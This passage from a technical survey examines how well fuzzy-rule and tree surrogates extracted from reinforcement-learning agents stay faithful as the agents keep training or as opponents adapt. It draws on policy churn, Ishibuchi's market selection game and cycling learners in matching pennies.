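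The spread of fidelity or return over several seeds, such as the quartiles that Gevaert and colleagues plot, has the same limitation. Suppose five extractions from the lander produce the one-rule policy about the left leg three times and the one about the right leg twice, and each matches the agent in 98% of the same recorded states. The spread in fidelity is zero, but the average Dice score over the ten pairs is only 0.4. Scores can also vary when the rules stay the same, since a single rule set with a true fidelity of 90% will usually score between 88% and 92% on different samples of 1,000 independent states.

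Testing one surrogate repeatedly is also different from repeating the extraction. The decision tree that Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled from a pole-balancing agent kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps each, which shows that the tree works from many starting positions. A second tree with different rules might work just as well, particularly as the first already balances the pole differently from the agent, by switching rapidly between a few force levels instead of adjusting the force smoothly.

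*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18 that matches a power-grid agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. The first split is on which busbar (a shared connection point in a substation) element 8 is connected to, and the paper presents the upper splits as evidence of how the policy works. The agreement figure can't show whether another extraction would also start with element 8. A tree this deep is unlikely to recur in full, but its first few splits might. Extracting the tree 100 times from fresh episodes and counting how often the first split uses element 8 would test this without retraining the agent.

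## Whether rules stay valid while an agent keeps training

Rules extracted from an agent describe its policy at the time of extraction. If the agent keeps training, its policy changes even when the environment stays the same, and the rules may stop matching it. The rules can lose more fidelity when more of the agent's actions change.

### A limit on the loss

Take an agent and a rule set that are both deterministic, and measure agreement over one fixed state distribution. If the rules disagree with the new policy in some state, then either they already disagreed with the old policy there or the agent has changed its action there. The share of disagreements can therefore grow by no more than the share of changed actions:

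F_new ≥ F_old − W,

where F_old and F_new are the rules' fidelity before and after the extra training, and W is the share of states in which the agent's action changed. This is a case of the triangle inequality: the distance from the rules to the new policy can't exceed the distance from the rules to the old policy plus the distance from the old policy to the new one.

Suppose rules extracted from an agent have a fidelity of 95%, and further training then changes the agent's action in 9% of states. In the worst case, all the changes occur where the rules were right, and fidelity falls to 86%. In the best case, the agent switches to the rules' action in the 5% of states where they were wrong, and the remaining changes affect 4% of states where they were right, so fidelity rises to 96%. If the changes are unrelated to the rules' errors, the result is close to the worst case. With two possible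 actions, fidelity would be 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09, or about 87%.

Fidelity can fall below 86% if the agent also starts visiting different states. The cart-pole surrogate discussed earlier matched its agent in 99% of states with a lean under 2° and in 80% of states between 2° and 6°. Its fidelity was 98% because the agent spent 95% of its time in the first range. If a few changed pushes let the pole swing wider, so that the agent spends only 80% of its time under 2°, fidelity drops to 95%, before counting the changed pushes themselves. In general, the lower limit on fidelity falls by the share of visits that move to other states, so if 10% of visits move, it drops from 86% to 76%.

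The states an agent visits can change greatly during training. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), an agent trained with PPO in a fixed maze of four rooms had learned by the 60th of 195 training rounds to avoid the bottom room, although the best route goes through it. Rules extracted at that point would be based on few decisions from the bottom room, so they would poorly predict the agent's behavior if it later learned the better route.

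### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, were the first to measure how many actions change from one learning update to the next. They trained two agents on 15 Atari games: DoubleDQN, a DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values, and R2D2, which adds a memory and learns from many games played in parallel. They then compared each agent's network before and after a single update, using states from its stored experience. The action with the highest Q-value changed in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2.

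In an informal survey, Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 people who work with such agents how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was roughly one. DoubleDQN makes an update every 16 frames, or about four times per second of play, so the fidelity of a set of rules could fall from 95% to 86% in a quarter of a second.

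The changes also continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where DoubleDQN's play was arguably optimal, about 5% of actions still changed with every update. This is possible because many policies can earn the same return. While the ball is far away, for example, it often doesn't matter whether the paddle moves up or down first.

The stored experience comes from many earlier versions of the agent, so these percentages may differ from those for the states the current version visits. The bound applies to either set of states, as long as fidelity and policy change are both measured on the same set.

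### What causes it

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions do the same thing | Offer all 18 Atari actions in every game, including redundant ones | Little change |
| Q-values are nearly tied | Use a learning method that widens the gaps between them | Substantially lower |
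| The agent's experience keeps changing | Train on data from a frozen policy | Still high |
| The learning targets keep moving | Train on the frozen policy's actual returns | Still high |
| A deep network spreads each change widely | Freeze every layer except the last | Sharply lower |

In the last test, the agent first trained normally for 50 million frames. After that, only the final layer kept training, so the agent's Q-values were weighted sums of fixed features (linear function approximation). Training even one more layer brought back much of the churn, and training further layers added to it.

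Their explanation is that updates are noisy because each uses a small random sample of 32 stored transitions, and that a single update can alter Q-values everywhere because all states share the weights of a deep network. Nearly tied Q-values make the effect worse because a slight shift is enough to change their order.

If this is right, an agent made of fuzzy rules might churn less than a deep network, because adjusting one rule mainly affects the states where that rule fires. Schaul and colleagues didn't test such agents.

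### Later measurements and attempts to reduce churn

Tang and Berseth extended the analysis to agents that train a separate policy network alongside their value estimates in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024). An update based on one batch of states also shifts the estimated values and the actions in other states. The next update starts from these shifted values and actions, so its direction is slightly off too, and the errors can compound.

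To weaken this chain, they added a penalty to the training objective. For a value network, the penalty is the average squared difference between the current and previous networks' Q-values on a separate batch of states. It clearly reduced churn and usually improved returns. Schaul and colleagues, however, found that churn helps agents explore. When they removed both random actions and most of the churn from DoubleDQN's behaviour, its performance collapsed in most games. The two findings are compatible if agents need some churn but usually have more than necessary. Schaul and colleagues' method for widening the gaps between Q-values is consistent with this explanation, since it reduced churn and agents using it still trained well without random actions.

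Lowering the learning rate is a less reliable remedy. Tang and Berseth expected it to reduce churn, but its effect on returns was mixed. Dividing the learning rate by 10 cut the return of TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, from 4,059 to 1,314 on a simulated walking task. Halving DoubleDQN's learning rate raised its score in a small version of the game Asterix from 15 to 19.

However, practitioners commonly lower the learning rate gradually during training, and churn decreases as they do. Tang and Berseth saw this with PPO, and Schaul and colleagues saw policy change fall to zero in another agent whose learning rate ended at zero. Rules extracted near the end of such a schedule should therefore stay valid longer than rules extracted in the middle.

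Rules might also stay accurate for longer if the training method widens the gaps between an agent's Q-values. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, wider gaps went with less churn. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, found wider gaps in an agent that combined an improved DQN with six newer techniques.

### Why the changes don't add up

The share of states in which a policy differs from the original is smaller than the sum of the changes at each update, because many changes reverse earlier ones. At 6% per update, that sum would reach 600% after a hundred updates, which is impossible as a share of states. If an agent with two actions switched its action in the same 10% of states at every update, it would return to its original policy after every second update.

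Schaul and colleagues compared versions of R2D2 that were many updates apart. The share of changed actions rose quickly and then levelled off, generally at 20% to 60% depending on the game. Little more had changed after 100 updates than after 20. DoubleDQN's pattern varied more between games. In Skiing, a single update changed almost as many actions as 100 updates did, while in Gravitar the changes accumulated. Tang and Berseth also found that DoubleDQN's changes grew with the number of updates, reaching over 20% of states in small versions of Atari games.

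Even with this levelling off, fidelity can fall sharply. If 20% of the agent's actions have changed, rules that started at 95% fidelity are now between 75% and 85%. If 60% have changed, the range is 35% to 45%. Fidelity falls even at the upper limits because the rules were wrong for only 5% of actions at the start, so most of the changes must have happened where the rules were right.

It is unknown how these changes in the agent's actions affect the content of a short rule set, because neither Schaul and colleagues nor Tang and Berseth extracted rules. If the states where the action changes are scattered, the best four rules may stay the same but become less accurate. If the agent changes its action throughout a region, such as whenever a lander is low and tilted, a rule about that region becomes wrong and needs replacing.

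Schaul and colleagues' results on Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to be under a falling ball, suggest that many late policy changes have little effect on the return. They could calculate the exact value of every action in this game, and found that well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, its policy changed mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference, such as when the ball was still high up. Rules that allow any of several equally good actions, like those of Coppens and colleagues, might stay valid despite these changes, though they would not predict the agent's exact move.

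### Testing the rules again

The network changes so much with each update that nobody can keep a rule set matched to it during training. A more practical approach is to let a saved copy of the network act while another copy trains, and to replace the acting copy at intervals. Rules extracted from the acting copy describe it until the next replacement. Schaul and colleagues tested such copies with DoubleDQN, for a different purpose. They kept most of the benefit of churn for exploration even when they replaced the copy only about every 1,000 updates, or four minutes of play. Longer intervals sometimes reduced performance, but this limit matters only if the acting copy also collects the training data.

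The old rules need to be tested against each new copy of the agent before anyone relies on them. One option is to query the new copy in the old recorded states and count the actions that changed, which gives the exact W for those states. This test misses states that only the new copy visits, so the rules also need to be tested on states from the new copy's own episodes.

Measured fidelity varies by chance when each test uses a new sample of states. For 1,000 independent states and a fidelity of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about one percentage point. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a fall from 90% to 89% is not evidence that the rules have become less accurate. Detecting a one-point fall takes about 4,900 independent states per test, according to Zhou and colleagues' formula for comparing surrogates.

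Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about one test in 20 will indicate a drop when nothing has changed. Requiring a drop of three standard errors (four points in this example) reduces the false-alarm rate to about one in 740, but smaller drops then go unnoticed.

Testing each rule separately can reveal a local failure that is hard to detect in overall fidelity. If a rule that determines the action in 2% of states becomes completely wrong, overall fidelity falls by at most two percentage points, which could be chance. But among 1,000 new states, about 20 fall under that rule, and a drop from 18 matches with the agent's action to none is too large to be chance.

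If the rules no longer hold, the operator can extract a new set from the updated agent. Some of the wording may change for reasons unrelated to the further training, because repeated extraction can produce different rules even from an unchanged agent. The grid method allows the operator to keep the fuzzy sets and refit only the consequents, which avoids much of this variation.

However, old decisions left in the record delay changes to the rules. In the cart-pole example, the rule for "leans right, swings left" had a sum of 1.11 for pushing left and 0.46 for pushing right. If the agent now pushes right there, the rule changes only after new decisions add more than 0.65 in total compatibility. With thousands of old decisions, the rule could stay wrong for a long time. The operator can discard the old decisions or discount them, as Ishibuchi and colleagues do with old rounds of their market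 game. It is often better to keep the old states and replace the recorded actions with those of the new copy of the agent.

### Rules that evolve with the agent

Evolving fuzzy systems automate such updates. Ordinary adaptive controllers adjust their parameters but keep a fixed structure, whereas evolving systems can also change their rules (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025, *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control*). *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes two main components of such a system. One adds rules, for example when the data enter a region that no existing rule covers, and simplifies them, while the other adjusts the parameters. The system processes data as they arrive and never has to retrain from scratch on all the past data.

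These systems are designed to handle concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. A surrogate's input is the state and its output is the agent's action, so further training causes concept drift even if the environment doesn't change. *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019) describes the usual response as detecting the drift, partly by tracking the age of each rule, and then adjusting the rules' antecedents and consequents. Gradual drift is harder to detect, and one remedy is to split rules in small steps.

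Suppose the rule "IF the pole leans right THEN push right" was accurate, but the agent has since learned to push left when a right-leaning pole is swinging back quickly. The rule is now wrong in only one part of the region it covers, so it can be split into "IF the pole leans right AND swings right THEN push right" and "IF the pole leans right AND swings left THEN push left". *ParaFIS* (2019), a gesture-recognition system, trains two possible replacements alongside every rule so that they are ready when drift occurs.

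Policy churn could mislead methods that update rules when they detect drift, because they may respond to actions that change and then change back a few updates later. A system that splits every rule that makes too many mistakes could then keep adding rules without capturing any lasting change in the policy. Updating the rules only when a new copy of the agent is deployed would keep the system from reacting to every reversal, though two copies can still differ by chance.

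Updating the rules also means readers have to learn each new version. Suppose the old rules still match the agent in 91% of states and new ones would match it in 95%. A reader who has fully learned the old rules predicts the agent's action correctly in 91% of states. If the same reader applies the new rules correctly in only 90% of states, they predict correctly in about 86%, assuming the agent has two actions and the reader's errors are independent of the rules' errors. The update helps only after the reader has had time to learn it, which may never happen if the next update comes first.

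Leite and colleagues recommend that new rules in an evolving controller first run in the background without controlling anything, or that a person review them before they take effect. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to test new rules against the agent and show readers which rules have changed and why. Leite and colleagues offer their recommendation as a direction for future research and don't test it, so it is unclear how often rules can change before people stop following them.

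Some operators replace an agent with one trained from scratch instead of continuing its training. The old rules may then fail even if both agents perform equally well. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making separate training runs produce similar policies. It makes the agent act more randomly wherever two estimates of the Q-values disagree, which keeps different runs from committing to different actions early. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude while returns stayed competitive. Smaller differences between runs would tighten the bound on how much fidelity the old rules can lose, but operators would still need to test those rules on the new agent.

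## Fuzzy rules in repeated market games

An agent that competes with other learners must also deal with opponents whose behaviour can change while it is still learning. Ishibuchi and colleagues studied this in 2003 with simulated traders that learn fuzzy rules during a repeated market game.

### The market selection game

A hundred players and five markets are scattered over a square map measuring 100 units on each side. In each of 1,000 rounds, every player has one product to sell and chooses a market without knowing what the others will choose. The more players choose a market, the lower its price. If X players choose it, each of them earns

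payoff = 200 − 3X − distance,

where 200 − 3X is the market's price and the distance between player and market is the cost of transport. If 20 players choose a market, its price is 140, and a player 30 units away earns 110. If 40 players choose it, the price falls to 80 and the same player earns 50.

After each round, players can work out what they would have earned in every other market. A player who had moved to a market that 20 others chose would have been the 21st there, so the price would have been 137.

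Ishibuchi and colleagues compared their rules with four simpler strategies. The table shows the average payoff when all 100 players use the same one.

| Strategy | How a player chooses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any market with equal probability | 84.8 |
| Nearest market | The market with the lowest transport cost | 108.0 |
| Last round's best | The market that would have paid most in the previous round | 47.2 |
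| Running average | The market with the highest average payoff so far, counting recent rounds more | 118.9 |

Choosing last round's best market fails because everyone reacts to the same prices. A market with few sellers has a high price, so many players move there, the price collapses and they leave. In the third round, two of the five markets had no sellers, and in the fourth, many players moved to those two.

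A running average dampens this reaction. After each round, a player's estimate for a market becomes 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. By the tenth round, the players were well spread across the markets, and they stayed that way.

The resulting average of 118.9 is close to the best possible. Ishibuchi and colleagues also let one randomly chosen player at a time move to its best market until no player could gain by moving. In 100 runs they found 27 different stable arrangements, all with average payoffs between 119.0 and 119.1. A genetic algorithm that maximized the group's average payoff reached only 119.2. Ishibuchi and colleagues attribute that approach to *Evolution of unplanned coordination in a market selection game* (Ishibuchi, Sakamoto and Nakashima, 2001).

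### Two ways to learn the rules

The rules use the five prices from the previous round as inputs and describe each as "low" or "high" by degree. A price of 80 or less is fully low and a price of 200 is fully high. Membership changes linearly in between, so a price of 110 is low to degree 0.75 and high to degree 0.25. Both memberships are 0.5 at 140, which is the price in every market when the players are evenly spread.

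Two labels for each of five prices give 2⁵ = 32 rules. Each price's two memberships sum to 1, as do the firing strengths of the 32 rules. Each player has its own rules because the best market depends on the player's location. Players choose at random in the first two rounds because learning requires the prices from one round and the payoffs from the next.

In the classification scheme, each rule's consequent is a market. This is the grid method with a memory that fades. After every round, each rule updates its sum for each market:

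new sum = γ × old sum + firing strength (added only for the market that would have paid the player most).

The firing strength comes from the previous round's prices, and γ is the discount rate, set to 0.9 in the main experiments. The sums then set the consequents and certainty grades as before, and one winning rule determines where the player goes.

For example, suppose a rule has sums of 2.0 for Market 3 and 1.0 for Market 5, and fires at 0.6 in two rounds in which Market 5 is the best choice. The sums are 1.8 and 1.5 after the first round, and 1.62 and 1.95 after the second, so the consequent switches to Market 5.

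In the value approximation scheme, each rule's consequent is a set of five numbers, one estimate of the coming payoff for each market. The player averages these numbers over all the rules, weighted by firing strength, and goes to the market with the highest average. The update after each round is

new value = old value + α × firing strength × (payoff − old value),

where α is the learning rate, set at 0.1, and the payoff is what the market paid or would have paid. All the values start at 200, the highest possible price.

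Each rule moves separately towards the observed payoff, a form of local fitting. Ishibuchi and colleagues chose this method because they wanted readable rules. When they instead adjusted the rules to reduce the error of the averaged estimate, the players earned almost the same payoffs, but the numbers in the rules were different.

### When play settles

When all 100 players used value approximation, they earned 118.8 on average over ten trials, almost the same as with running averages. Ishibuchi and colleagues print rules only for Player 1. In the trial they analyse, no player changed markets after the 14th round.

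The most influential rule applies when Market 4's price was high and the other four prices were low. It assigns Markets 1 to 5 values of 70.6, 87.3, 94.3, 58.1 and 121.8. Six other rules with different price conditions assign values within about one point of these, so all seven favour Market 5.

As Ishibuchi and colleagues explain, the values agree because the prices had stopped changing. This also limits what a reader can learn from the values, because the fuzzy sets overlap, so one set of prices activates many rules at once and all of them are trained on the same payoffs. A rule that begins "IF Market 5 was low" may have been learned without any round in which Market 5 was crowded, so it is not evidence about what the player should do after such a round.

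Even the small differences between the rules come from the starting value of 200, not from prices. The most influential rule's firing strengths add up to 41.4 over the 1,000 rounds, or about 0.041 per round. With α = 0.1, each update removes 0.41% of the gap between value and payoff, so 1.6% of the original gap remains at the end. For a rule with a total of 37.6, 2.3% remains. If Market 5 would have paid 120.5 in every round, these remaining gaps would give values of 121.8 and 122.4, which match those printed for Market 5 in the rules with those totals.

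The remnant is larger for rules that seldom fire. A rule with a total firing strength of 15 would keep 22% of the gap and give Market 5 a value of about 138, although the market never paid that much. The seven printed rules account for 27% of the total firing strength, so most of the player's estimate comes from the 25 unprinted rules.

Play was also fairly stable when Ishibuchi and colleagues randomly assigned the four simple strategies and the two fuzzy schemes to the players. Over 200 trials, players using classification earned 118.8 on average and those using value approximation earned 118.6. Even players who chose the previous round's best market earned 115.9, because only about one player in six did so, too few to form a large crowd. The rules printed for Player 1 again favoured Market 5 under every listed combination of prices in both schemes.

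### When every player uses classification

When all 100 players used the classification scheme, they earned 61.6 on average, less than they would have by choosing at random, because crowds kept forming throughout the 1,000 rounds. Payoffs and rules also differed between trials, which Ishibuchi and colleagues attribute to the random choices in the first two rounds.

The update formula suggests how such a small accident can have lasting effects. After the second round, each player has learned from a single example. Every rule that fired has a positive sum for one market and zero for the rest, so all these rules have the same consequent, with a certainty grade of 1. In the third round, the players therefore choose the market where they would have earned most in the second, the strategy that produces crowds. When Ishibuchi and colleagues started the sums at random numbers between 0 and 1 instead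 of zero, the average payoff rose to 114.6.

The seven rules printed from one of these trials all lead Player 1 to choose Market 5, and together they determined its choice in 973 rounds. This was sensible, since Market 5 was the best choice for Player 1 in 864 rounds. Many other players were switching back and forth between markets in the same trial, so one player's rules can be a poor guide to how the rest behave.

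The certainty grades contain information that the consequents don't. The most used rule applies when only Market 1's price was low, and has a grade of 0.95. The second most used applies when only Market 4's price was low, and has a grade of 0.60. With five markets, these grades mean that Market 5 has 96% of the discounted evidence in the first rule and 68% in the second, so it was a safer choice after a low price in Market 1 than after a low price in Market 4.

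### Ninety-nine players who oscillate

The rules are most informative when prices change in a regular pattern. Ishibuchi and colleagues produced such a pattern by having 99 players choose last round's best market while one player learned. They ran 100 trials, each with a different learner. The learner earned 164.2 on average with either fuzzy scheme, compared with 121.9 when it always chose the nearest market and 114.9 when it used running averages.

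With the classification scheme, two of Player 1's rules determined its choice in 993 of the 1,000 rounds:

- IF Markets 1 and 3 were low AND Markets 2, 4 and 5 were high THEN choose Market 3 (499 rounds).
- IF Markets 1 and 3 were high AND Markets 2, 4 and 5 were low THEN choose Market 5 (494 rounds).

Both rules have a certainty grade of 1. They send the player to whichever of Markets 3 and 5 had the lower price in the previous round. A low price meant that a crowd had just been there and was about to leave.

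The value approximation scheme led to the same choices. The table shows the three most influential rules and their values for the five markets.

| Previous prices, Markets 1 to 5 | Total firing strength | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low, high, high | 485.3 | 131.5 | 64.5 | 152.6 | −1.2 | 75.6 |
| High, low, high, low, low | 338.7 | −45.5 | 148.5 | 38.6 | 106.8 | 174.6 |
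| High, high, high, low, low | 147.3 | −45.5 | 148.5 | 38.6 | 106.8 | 174.6 |

The last two rules have identical values, almost certainly because they fired in the same rounds. Their firing strengths are in the ratio 70 to 30, which a price of about 116 in Market 2 would produce. The market had two typical states, but one of them lies across the boundary between two labels, so someone reading the three rules might think there were three.

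The values also show how much the price conditions add to earnings. Always choosing Market 5 would earn 75.6 and 174.6 in alternate rounds, or about 125 on average, while switching between Markets 3 and 5 earns about 164. In settled play, by contrast, rules with price conditions earned no more than running averages that ignore prices. A simple way to check whether a rule set's conditions matter is therefore to compare it with the best strategy that ignores them.

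These two rules work only while the other 99 players keep oscillating. One extra seller lowers a market's price by just 3, so a single learner barely disturbs the pattern. If many players followed the same rules, their combined choices would move prices enough to change it.

### A change of opponents after round 500

Ishibuchi and colleagues also tested what happens when the opponents change strategy. For 500 rounds, the other 99 players chose the nearest market, so their choices never varied. After that, they chose the previous round's best market. Both fuzzy schemes adapted rapidly, and Player 1's final rules were almost the same as those it learned when its opponents had oscillated from the beginning. *Designing a Decision Making System for a Market-Selection Game* (Ishibuchi, Oh and Nakashima, 1999), an earlier study, also examined changes in how the markets set their prices.

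How fast the classification scheme adapts depends on the discount rate. Suppose a rule fires with strength 1 in every round, and Market 3 has been the best choice for a long time. The rule's sum for Market 3 is then close to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Now Market 5 becomes the best choice. After m more rounds, the sums are

Market 3: γ^m/(1 − γ)

Market 5: (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ).

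Market 5 overtakes Market 3 once γ^m falls below one half, which takes ln 2/(−ln γ) rounds, rounded up. That is 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting (γ = 1), old and new rounds count equally, so Market 5 has to be the best choice for more rounds than Market 3 was. After 500 rounds with the old opponents, a rule that always fired fully would take about 500 more to change.

The table sets these calculated delays beside the results of the experiments.

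| Discount rate | Calculated delay | Adaptation after round 500 | Average payoff when all 100 players use the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 rounds | Fast | 42.0 |
| 0.9 | 7 rounds | Fast | 61.6 |
| 0.99 | 69 rounds | Slow | Not reported |
| 1 | As long as the earlier history | Slow | 100.6 |

A short memory helps a single learner track changes in its opponents' behavior, but if all the learners have short memories, they rush to the same markets. The best discount rate therefore depends on how many other players learn the same way.

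A rule's actual delay also depends on how strongly it fires before and after the change. At γ = 0.9, a rule that fired at 0.1 before the change and fires at 1 afterwards switches after one round. If the strengths are reversed, it takes 23 rounds. A rule that fires only in alternate rounds, as the two main rules do against oscillating opponents, switches after four firings, or about eight rounds. This is hardly longer than 7 rounds because the old sums fade even when the rule doesn't fire.

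A rule that stops firing keeps the same conclusion and certainty grade, because all its sums shrink by the same factor in each round. After 100 rounds at γ = 0.9, less than 0.003% of the old evidence is left. This does the player little harm, because a single new example will outweigh what remains. But someone reading the list could see a rule with a grade of 1 and not realize that its evidence is 100 rounds old. Printing the sums, or the round in which each rule last fired, would prevent this mistake.

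In the value approximation scheme, the delay depends on the learning rate and on how strongly a rule fires. At full firing strength, a rule covers half the distance to a new payoff in 7 rounds at α = 0.1, 69 at 0.01 and 693 at 0.001. Ishibuchi and colleagues likewise found rates of 0.01 and 0.001 too low for rapid adaptation. Weak firing always slows a rule down in this scheme. If all five prices are 140, each of the 32 rules fires at only 0.03 and takes about 222 rounds to cover half the distance at α = 0.1. In the classification scheme, equally weak firing before and after the change does not affect the delay, because it reduces the old and new evidence by the same factor.

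During these delays the player loses money, but its rules still describe it correctly because it acts on them. If an operator used the same discounted sums to update a surrogate, however, the surrogate's rules would misdescribe the teacher until the delay ended. The delay would help when the teacher's policy churns. At γ = 0.9, a long-established rule that always fires fully would keep its consequent if the teacher changed its action for six decisions and then changed it back.

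### Rules that are the player, and rules about a trader

The rules in the market game are the player's own policy, so there is no separate teacher against which to measure fidelity. The experiments show what players learn and how fast they adapt, but not how well a surrogate can follow another agent as it adapts.

However, a few printed rules are a kind of surrogate for the full set of 32. In the classification scheme, one winning rule determines the choice, so a shortened list makes the same choice as the full set whenever it includes the winner. Against oscillating opponents, Player 1's three printed rules won in 997 of the 1,000 rounds. In the game with mixed strategies, its seven printed rules won in only 703, although the omitted rules may often have chosen Market 5 too. These counts don't quite measure fidelity, because Ishibuchi and colleagues print each rule's consequent as it stood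 after the last round, and it may have been different earlier.

All the printed rules are for Player 1, and most come from single trials. Player 1's position on the map makes Market 5 attractive, and players elsewhere would have other rules.

The players also receive more information than most reinforcement-learning agents do. After each round, they update the values of all five markets, including the four they didn't choose. An ordinary agent gets feedback only on the action it took, so it has to try other actions now and then. Ishibuchi and colleagues had used this kind of learning in earlier studies of the game. If Player 1 had learned that way and settled on Market 5, its values for the other markets would have been based on a few early visits and could have been badly out of date. The readable values in the 2003 rules therefore depend partly on unusually complete feedback.

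Members of the same group later extracted rules from a separate trader, so these rules are a surrogate in the proper sense. In *Understanding the Behavior of a Trading Agent through Fuzzy Rule-Extraction*, Kitano, Nakashima and Ishibuchi (2005) started from the trading history of a software agent in an artificial futures market and treated its strategy as unknown. The rules' conditions refer to previous spot prices (prices for immediate delivery), and each consequent is to buy, sell or do nothing. They presented the rules visually to explain the agent's behaviour and pointed out that the method could also be applied to human traders.

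Unlike Player 1's rules, such rules can misdescribe the trader they are meant to explain. If the trader also considers how much it already owns, it can make different trades after identical price histories, and no rule about prices alone will predict both. One way to detect this is to extract the rules from the first part of the history and compare their predictions with the trades in the rest. The comparison should cover buying, selling and doing nothing separately.

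A highly profitable trader may also be worth copying for its profits. In *A genetic approach to the design of autonomous agents for futures trading*, Nakashima, Yokota and Shoji (2007) copied such a trader into a new one with a fixed number of rules. They used a genetic algorithm to search for the antecedents that best represented the original trader, and took the consequents from its trading history.

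Nakashima, Ariyama and Ishibuchi (2003), in *Extracting linguistic knowledge and its use as decision support*, selected a small number of rules from a fuzzy agent that had learned to trade in a virtual futures market and showed them to human participants. The participants made better trading decisions with the rules, and a statistical test supported the difference. This is evidence that the rules contained useful knowledge about the market and that people could apply it, but it doesn't show whether the participants could have predicted the agent's trades.

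More recently, *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) distilled a trading agent into a linear policy, which computes a score for each action from weighted inputs. The agent receives prices, trading volumes and time information, and can bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market. The weights revealed a simple pattern based on the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. As a fuzzy rule, it would be roughly "IF the volume of buying offers is high compared with selling offers THEN bet on a rise". The pattern makes economic sense because strong demand tends to push the price up, but it is profitable only when trading costs nothing. The agent's reward counted only price changes, so it was not trained to judge when a trade would be worth its cost.

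## Why rules may not settle when several agents learn together

An agent that trains alone faces a fixed problem. The cart and pole, for example, obey the same physics however often the agent changes its policy. When several agents learn together, as the traders in the market game did, each agent's problem changes as the others change their policies. Rules can then go out of date because the actions they describe no longer earn as much reward, which is a separate cause from policy churn.

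### Matching pennies, round by round

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. Its only Nash equilibrium (a combination of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy) is for both to play heads half the time.

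Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × payoff), then rescales them to add up to 1. The payoff is what the action earns on average against the opponent's current probabilities, and η is the learning rate, here 0.5.

The matcher starts by playing heads 80% of the time and the opponent 50%. Both of the matcher's actions then earn 0 on average, so it stays at 80%. The opponent earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 with heads and 0.6 with tails. Its new weights are 0.5 × exp(−0.3) = 0.370 and 0.5 × exp(0.3) = 0.675, so it now plays heads with probability 0.370/(0.370 + 0.675), or 35%. The table shows every second round.

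| Round | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads | Matcher prefers | Opponent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | Heads | Neither |
| 3 | 75% | 23% | Heads | Tails |
| 5 | 47% | 12% | Tails | Tails |
| 7 | 16% | 18% | Tails | Tails |
| 9 | 7% | 49.9% | Tails | Tails, barely |
| 11 | 10% | 85% | Tails | Heads |
| 13 | 33% | 96% | Tails | Heads |
| 15 | 76% | 97% | Heads | Heads |
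| 17 | 95% | 89% | Heads | Heads |
| 19 | 99% | 56% | Heads | Heads |

The opponent moves towards tails to avoid the matcher, the matcher follows, and the opponent moves back to heads. In the first 50 rounds, the matcher's preferred action reverses in rounds 5, 14, 26 and 42. The rule "play heads" predicts the matcher correctly 75% of the time in round 3, 7% in round 9 and 95% in round 17. Better extraction would not help, because "play heads" was the best single prediction in round 3, when the rule was extracted.

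Average play, by contrast, slowly approaches the equilibrium. Over the first 19 rounds, the matcher plays heads 52% of the time and the opponent 58%. Over 50 rounds, the figures are 51% and 57%. Meanwhile, the swings get wider. By round 50, the matcher's probability of heads has been as low as 0.2% and as high as 99.9%.

### Cycling, divergence and chaos

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that such cycling is typical of a family of learning methods that includes multiplicative weights. In these methods, a player chooses the policy that maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty that discourages committing to one action. They studied a version in which players adjust continuously instead of in rounds. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path of play repeatedly returns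 arbitrarily close to its starting point. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

Their proof uses a quantity that stays constant during learning. In matching pennies with multiplicative weights, it amounts to the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads. The product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04 at the start of the example but would be 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so players who adjust continuously can never reach it.

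Players who learn in rounds overshoot a little with each update, and in the example the product falls to 0.003 by round 19. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play moves away from this kind of equilibrium and towards extreme probabilities. This also holds when players lower their learning rates over time.

Regret, the usual performance measure for such learners, doesn't reveal any of this. It is the average payoff a player gives up compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. For the continuous version, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play moves towards equilibrium, but their current policies can still cycle. For players who learn in rounds, the general guarantee requires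 a shrinking learning rate. However, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that regret also vanishes under gradient descent with a fixed rate in games with two actions per player, even though play diverges from equilibrium.

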